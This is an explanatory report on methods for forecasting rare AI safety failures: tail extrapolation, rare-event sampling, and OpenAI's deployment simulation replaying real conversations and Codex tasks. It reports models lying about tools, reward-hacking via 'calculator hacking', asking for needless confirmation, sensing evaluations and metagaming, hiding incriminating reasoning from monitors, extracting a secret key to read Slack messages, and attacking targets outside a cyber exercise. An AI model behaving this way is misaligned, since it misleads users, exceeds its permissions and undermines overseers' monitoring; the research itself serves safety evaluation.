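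Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test may not contain the most dangerous kind of query. If that kind makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of query, and the forecast may be far too low.

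Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. This can happen because the test set lacks some kind of prompt, or because the forecast extends a straight line where the true trend is curved. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than a straight line implies, and too high if they become rare faster.

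Checking the shape of the tail takes much more data than fitting a line to it. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the tail index of toxicity scores. The index is zero when a straight line fits the tail and positive when the tail is heavier. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so nearly all of the apparent effect was due to chance.

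Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 scores from the tail of each distribution. Jones and colleagues need only ten because they assume the tail's shape instead of estimating it, but ten scores are too few to check that assumption. The choice of scale also matters. When Zhou converted the toxicity probabilities to log-odds, the index for four models fell to between −0.18 and 0, so on that scale the straight line would be roughly right or somewhat too high.

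Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Without a safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak on new tasks rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

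Their main method therefore blocks the parts of each update that would raise a task's risk score. It reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment and 14-fold for an agent navigating around traps, and it lowered the worst risk in both. A model could still learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password after the part of its answer that the score covers. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer answers from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained model never leaked it.

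### Measuring very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton study a related problem, the probability that a random input makes a model produce one particular token. Their models use greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the input. Jones and colleagues instead treat each query as having its own probability of failure, and try to predict the highest of these probabilities.

Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4 billion random inputs from each of eight artificial distributions to find tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then limited their estimation methods to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

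The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs that favour the rare token more often than normal, then gave those inputs less weight to compensate, so an input drawn ten times as often counted a tenth as much. A second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. Its better version splits the model's activations for each sample into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

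Activation extrapolation could still be useful where searching for inputs is impractical. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

Such small probabilities matter because of distribution shift. If no input is more than 10,000 times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the density-ratio bound implies that a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ on the test distribution is at most $10^{-5}$ in deployment. A test of 1,000 inputs with no failures gives an upper limit of only 0.003, and multiplying that by 10,000 gives 30, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

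Which estimator is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q}-\log\frac{p}{q}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a score with an adjustable penalty for underestimates, and a new estimator that divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine successive steps with a 10% chance each make a one-in-a-billion event. With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, the new estimator beat activation extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate.

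### Making failures more common

Several methods from 2026 estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt by sampling from a less safe version of the model. Suppose the original model fails once in a million answers and the altered version fails in 10% of them. A thousand samples from the altered version would contain about 100 failures, with an average weight of 0.00001, whereas a thousand from the original would probably contain none.

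Angell and colleagues create the altered version by changing the model's internal activations, for example by weakening the signal associated with refusing a request. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly increase the probability of a harmful answer. When another model reworded one request 25 times without trying to break the safety training, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst version.

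These estimates count any answer that a judge considers harmful, so they can replace the single fixed answer in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test, because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests and the group that simulated deployment was only about twice as large as the other.

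Reichherzer and colleagues start with a model before and after safety fine-tuning. They reverse the change fine-tuning made to the token probabilities and exaggerate it until failures are common enough to count. They use the failures in one batch of 1,024 answers to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with the size of this adjustment, then extrapolate back to the unadjusted model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to roughly one in 100,000. They tested the method only on short coding tasks with one 8-billion-parameter model.

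Importance sampling on the same batches worked well when a failure could take only one form. But on one longer task, its estimated failure rate was 77 times too low, because the altered model's failures did not include the programs that make up the real model's failures. This is the problem of missing support again, since weighting cannot make up for failures absent from the sample. Extrapolation gave an estimate 31% too high on that task, but its estimates on others were about eight times too low and five times too high.

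For still rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, using a signal that requires no examples of it. For events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

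When failures are this rare, the judge that labels answers can become the main source of error. Angell and colleagues warn that the language models they use as judges make mistakes. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, about 100 of every 101 reported failures will be false alarms.

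## Replaying real conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only against simulated deployments. A company that runs a popular chatbot can also check its forecasts against the released model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. In this method, called deployment simulation, an unreleased model answers messages from recent conversations. The researchers use its answers to forecast how often it will misbehave, then compare the forecasts with how often it does after release.

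### One new reply per conversation

Suppose OpenAI plans to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Software first removes account details and identifying information from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. The researchers pick user messages at random from these conversations. They discard everything after each chosen message and call what remains the prefix. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any they want to track to their existing list. For each item on the list, they write a grading prompt, which a language model uses to label every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. The researchers freeze the forecasts and grading prompts, then apply the same prompts to real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release.

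Only the last reply comes from the new model. The user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies come from the old conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would react to GPT-5.4, or how GPT-5.4 would continue after several replies of its own. Open-loop driving tests have the same limitation. Williams and colleagues regenerate a single reply because simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, though the paper gives no figures for these.

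Running the new model avoids the problem of missing support. GPT-5.2's logs may contain no examples of a habit that only GPT-5.4 has, but the simulation takes only the prefixes from the logs, and GPT-5.4 generates the replies.

### Four releases and twenty behaviours

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It excludes users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI staff and conversations with file attachments. The forecasts therefore describe only part of what people do with the models.

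Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

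The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content behaviours. The second method used the previous model's rate for each behaviour as the prediction.

### Did the forecasts beat simpler guesses?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. We can compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts on 27 changes, one for each of nine behaviours in each of three new releases.

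| Size of the real change | Number of changes | Simulation got the direction right | Challenging Prompts got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism. Its prompts on that subject had produced no failures in any of the models, so it predicted no change. Of the other 10 large changes, the simulation predicted 9 correctly and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

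Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. Across 60 pairs, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Some of the behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and these differences don't change much from one model to the next. GPT-5.2's old rates predict GPT-5.4's 20 rates about as well as the simulation does, with a correlation of about 0.87 compared with 0.88 for the simulation, and a median error of about 1.5 for both.

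In the main registered test, the simulation's log loss, averaged over all 20 behaviours, was no lower than that from assuming unchanged rates (one-sided p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determined this result. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one assistant reply.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
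| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts the model knows to be untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated the rate of false statements of fact by more than a factor of two, and this error cancelled the benefit of the correct prediction in the overall score.

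The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Looking only at large changes favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong there, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change. But the simulation can warn of a change, which is impossible if we assume that nothing will change.

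The overall comparison is sensitive to a single copying error. With the forecasts frozen in April, the p-value was 0.20. The researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. Correcting this raised the p-value to its final value of 0.66. The simulation did better than the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a separate error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

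### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

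Chance can't explain a gap this large. At the real rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases, compared with three or four at the forecast rate. A forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been only about three times too low.

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding a new behaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and in the retrospective study the audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. The audit can therefore work even when the forecast is unreliable, because it needs only some examples of a behaviour, not an accurate estimate of how often it occurs.

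Williams and colleagues had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above a rate of about 0.003%. They found none in real conversations. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 turns, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this is one behaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common.

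### Separating the simulator from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own conversations. Let $r(5.4)$ be a behaviour's real rate with GPT-5.4, and $r(5.4\to Y)$ its rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$ in the simulation. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then has two factors:

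$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}$$

In the first factor on the right, both rates come from GPT-5.4 in its own conversations, so any difference is due to the simulated environment. In the second, the environment is the same and only the prefixes differ. A forecast can be right by accident if the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it.

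The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the models through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected.

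The limit of 2.5 is also some evidence that regenerating a single reply is enough. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies and users' reactions to them, while prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations do not. If feedback between model and user strongly affected these behaviours, the two sets of prefixes should have produced very different rates. A new model that differs more from the old one could still change conversations more.

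More recent conversations might reduce the error from changed prefixes. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. Changes in the kinds of questions people ask or OpenAI's updates to the system prompt could cause this.

OpenAI had already used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, forecast that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the company's harassment policy without safeguards outside the model. It also warned that such estimates can be biased, sometimes significantly, because GPT-5.4's simulated rates still differed from its real ones on the same distribution of conversations. The simulation predicted more false statements of fact from GPT-5.5, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying information from the conversations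 had produced false alarms.

### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Real prefixes may also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that this awareness had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend.

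Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified complete conversations as real use or evaluation. One monitor flagged reasoning which stated that the model was undergoing an alignment test. A second monitor flagged metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the model.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be an evaluation | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
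|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

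Similar percentages don't prove that a model can't distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, because the detector judged each conversation separately and might have done better at comparing a real reply with a simulated one. The table also doesn't show an advantage over every existing test. OpenAI says many of its evaluations, including Challenging Prompts, already use real conversations.

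### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on the world outside the conversation. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change code or contact other computers. Reconstructing the original environment is often impossible, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. This simulator could see the original run, so it could give the same answer to the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and it had a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

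In a test of how realistic the result was, GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs without the extra information and in 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI repeated this kind of comparison for later releases, most recently in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One way to interpret the percentages is to assume that the judge recognises the real run in a share $q$ of pairs and guesses in the rest. It would then pick the simulated run in $(1-q)/2$ of all pairs.

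| Comparison | Simulated run taken for the real one | Implied share of real runs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, no extra information | 11.6% | 77% |
| Williams and colleagues, all extra information | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 system card | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | 42.6% | 15% |

The 49.5% is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers had alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's for eight rounds, so the simulator had adapted to that judge. The comparison for GPT-6 Astra used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, but the agent had changed too, so either change could explain the lower figure.

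OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated misaligned actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times, and flagged neither at level 4. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Minor problems were flagged in 13.6% of tasks with Astra, down from 19.5% with Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

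Evaluation awareness makes this improvement harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so comparing Astra with them can't separate Astra's tendency to suspect a test from flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3. This suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on awareness the models put into words, but the check can't detect awareness they kept out of their reasoning.

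A related problem is that the monitor judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought. The same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less.

Replayed tasks still seem to raise far less suspicion than artificial ones. In Apollo Research's tests of strategic deception and sabotage, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

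### Audits with public conversations

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers cannot replay them. WildChat is a public substitute containing about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The participants agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given way 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for a decision about any single behaviour.

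*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a longer analysis with five models, in which WildChat conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one. The conversations predate this behaviour by at least a year, so the hacking must have come from the model.

Sheahan and Carroll report that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours related to tools and longer tasks as for the rest. This ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, and a few very small counts may have inflated it. Larger errors for these six behaviours are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

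Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant. But the effect depends on the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one would expect when the evidence of uncertainty is in the reasoning.

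Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial high-stakes conversations. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

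Models rank surprisingly similarly on everyday chats and invented emergencies. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as made-up facts. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out a shared bias.

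### New uses, graders and rare failures

All these forecasts depend on the new model receiving messages similar to those its predecessor received. The four releases in the study were successive versions of one product. A model that can suddenly do a new kind of work will attract new requests, and old conversations contain few or none of them. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about such jumps in capability.

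The same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so comparing the two doesn't test the grader. If it misses half of all cases of harassment, both numbers will be half the true rate and the forecast will look accurate. False alarms matter too. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 20,000 would add 5 cases per 100,000 turns, more than the total rate measured for self-harm (3.7). OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but graders for dishonest behaviour often need to see the model's intentions in its reasoning, and future models may reason less openly.

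OpenAI estimates that replaying conversations cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours conversations likely to go wrong. Evaluators could also extrapolate from more common failures, but neither approach helps with dangers that no past conversation resembles.

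For those, developers still need tests that construct the dangerous situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, put GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.
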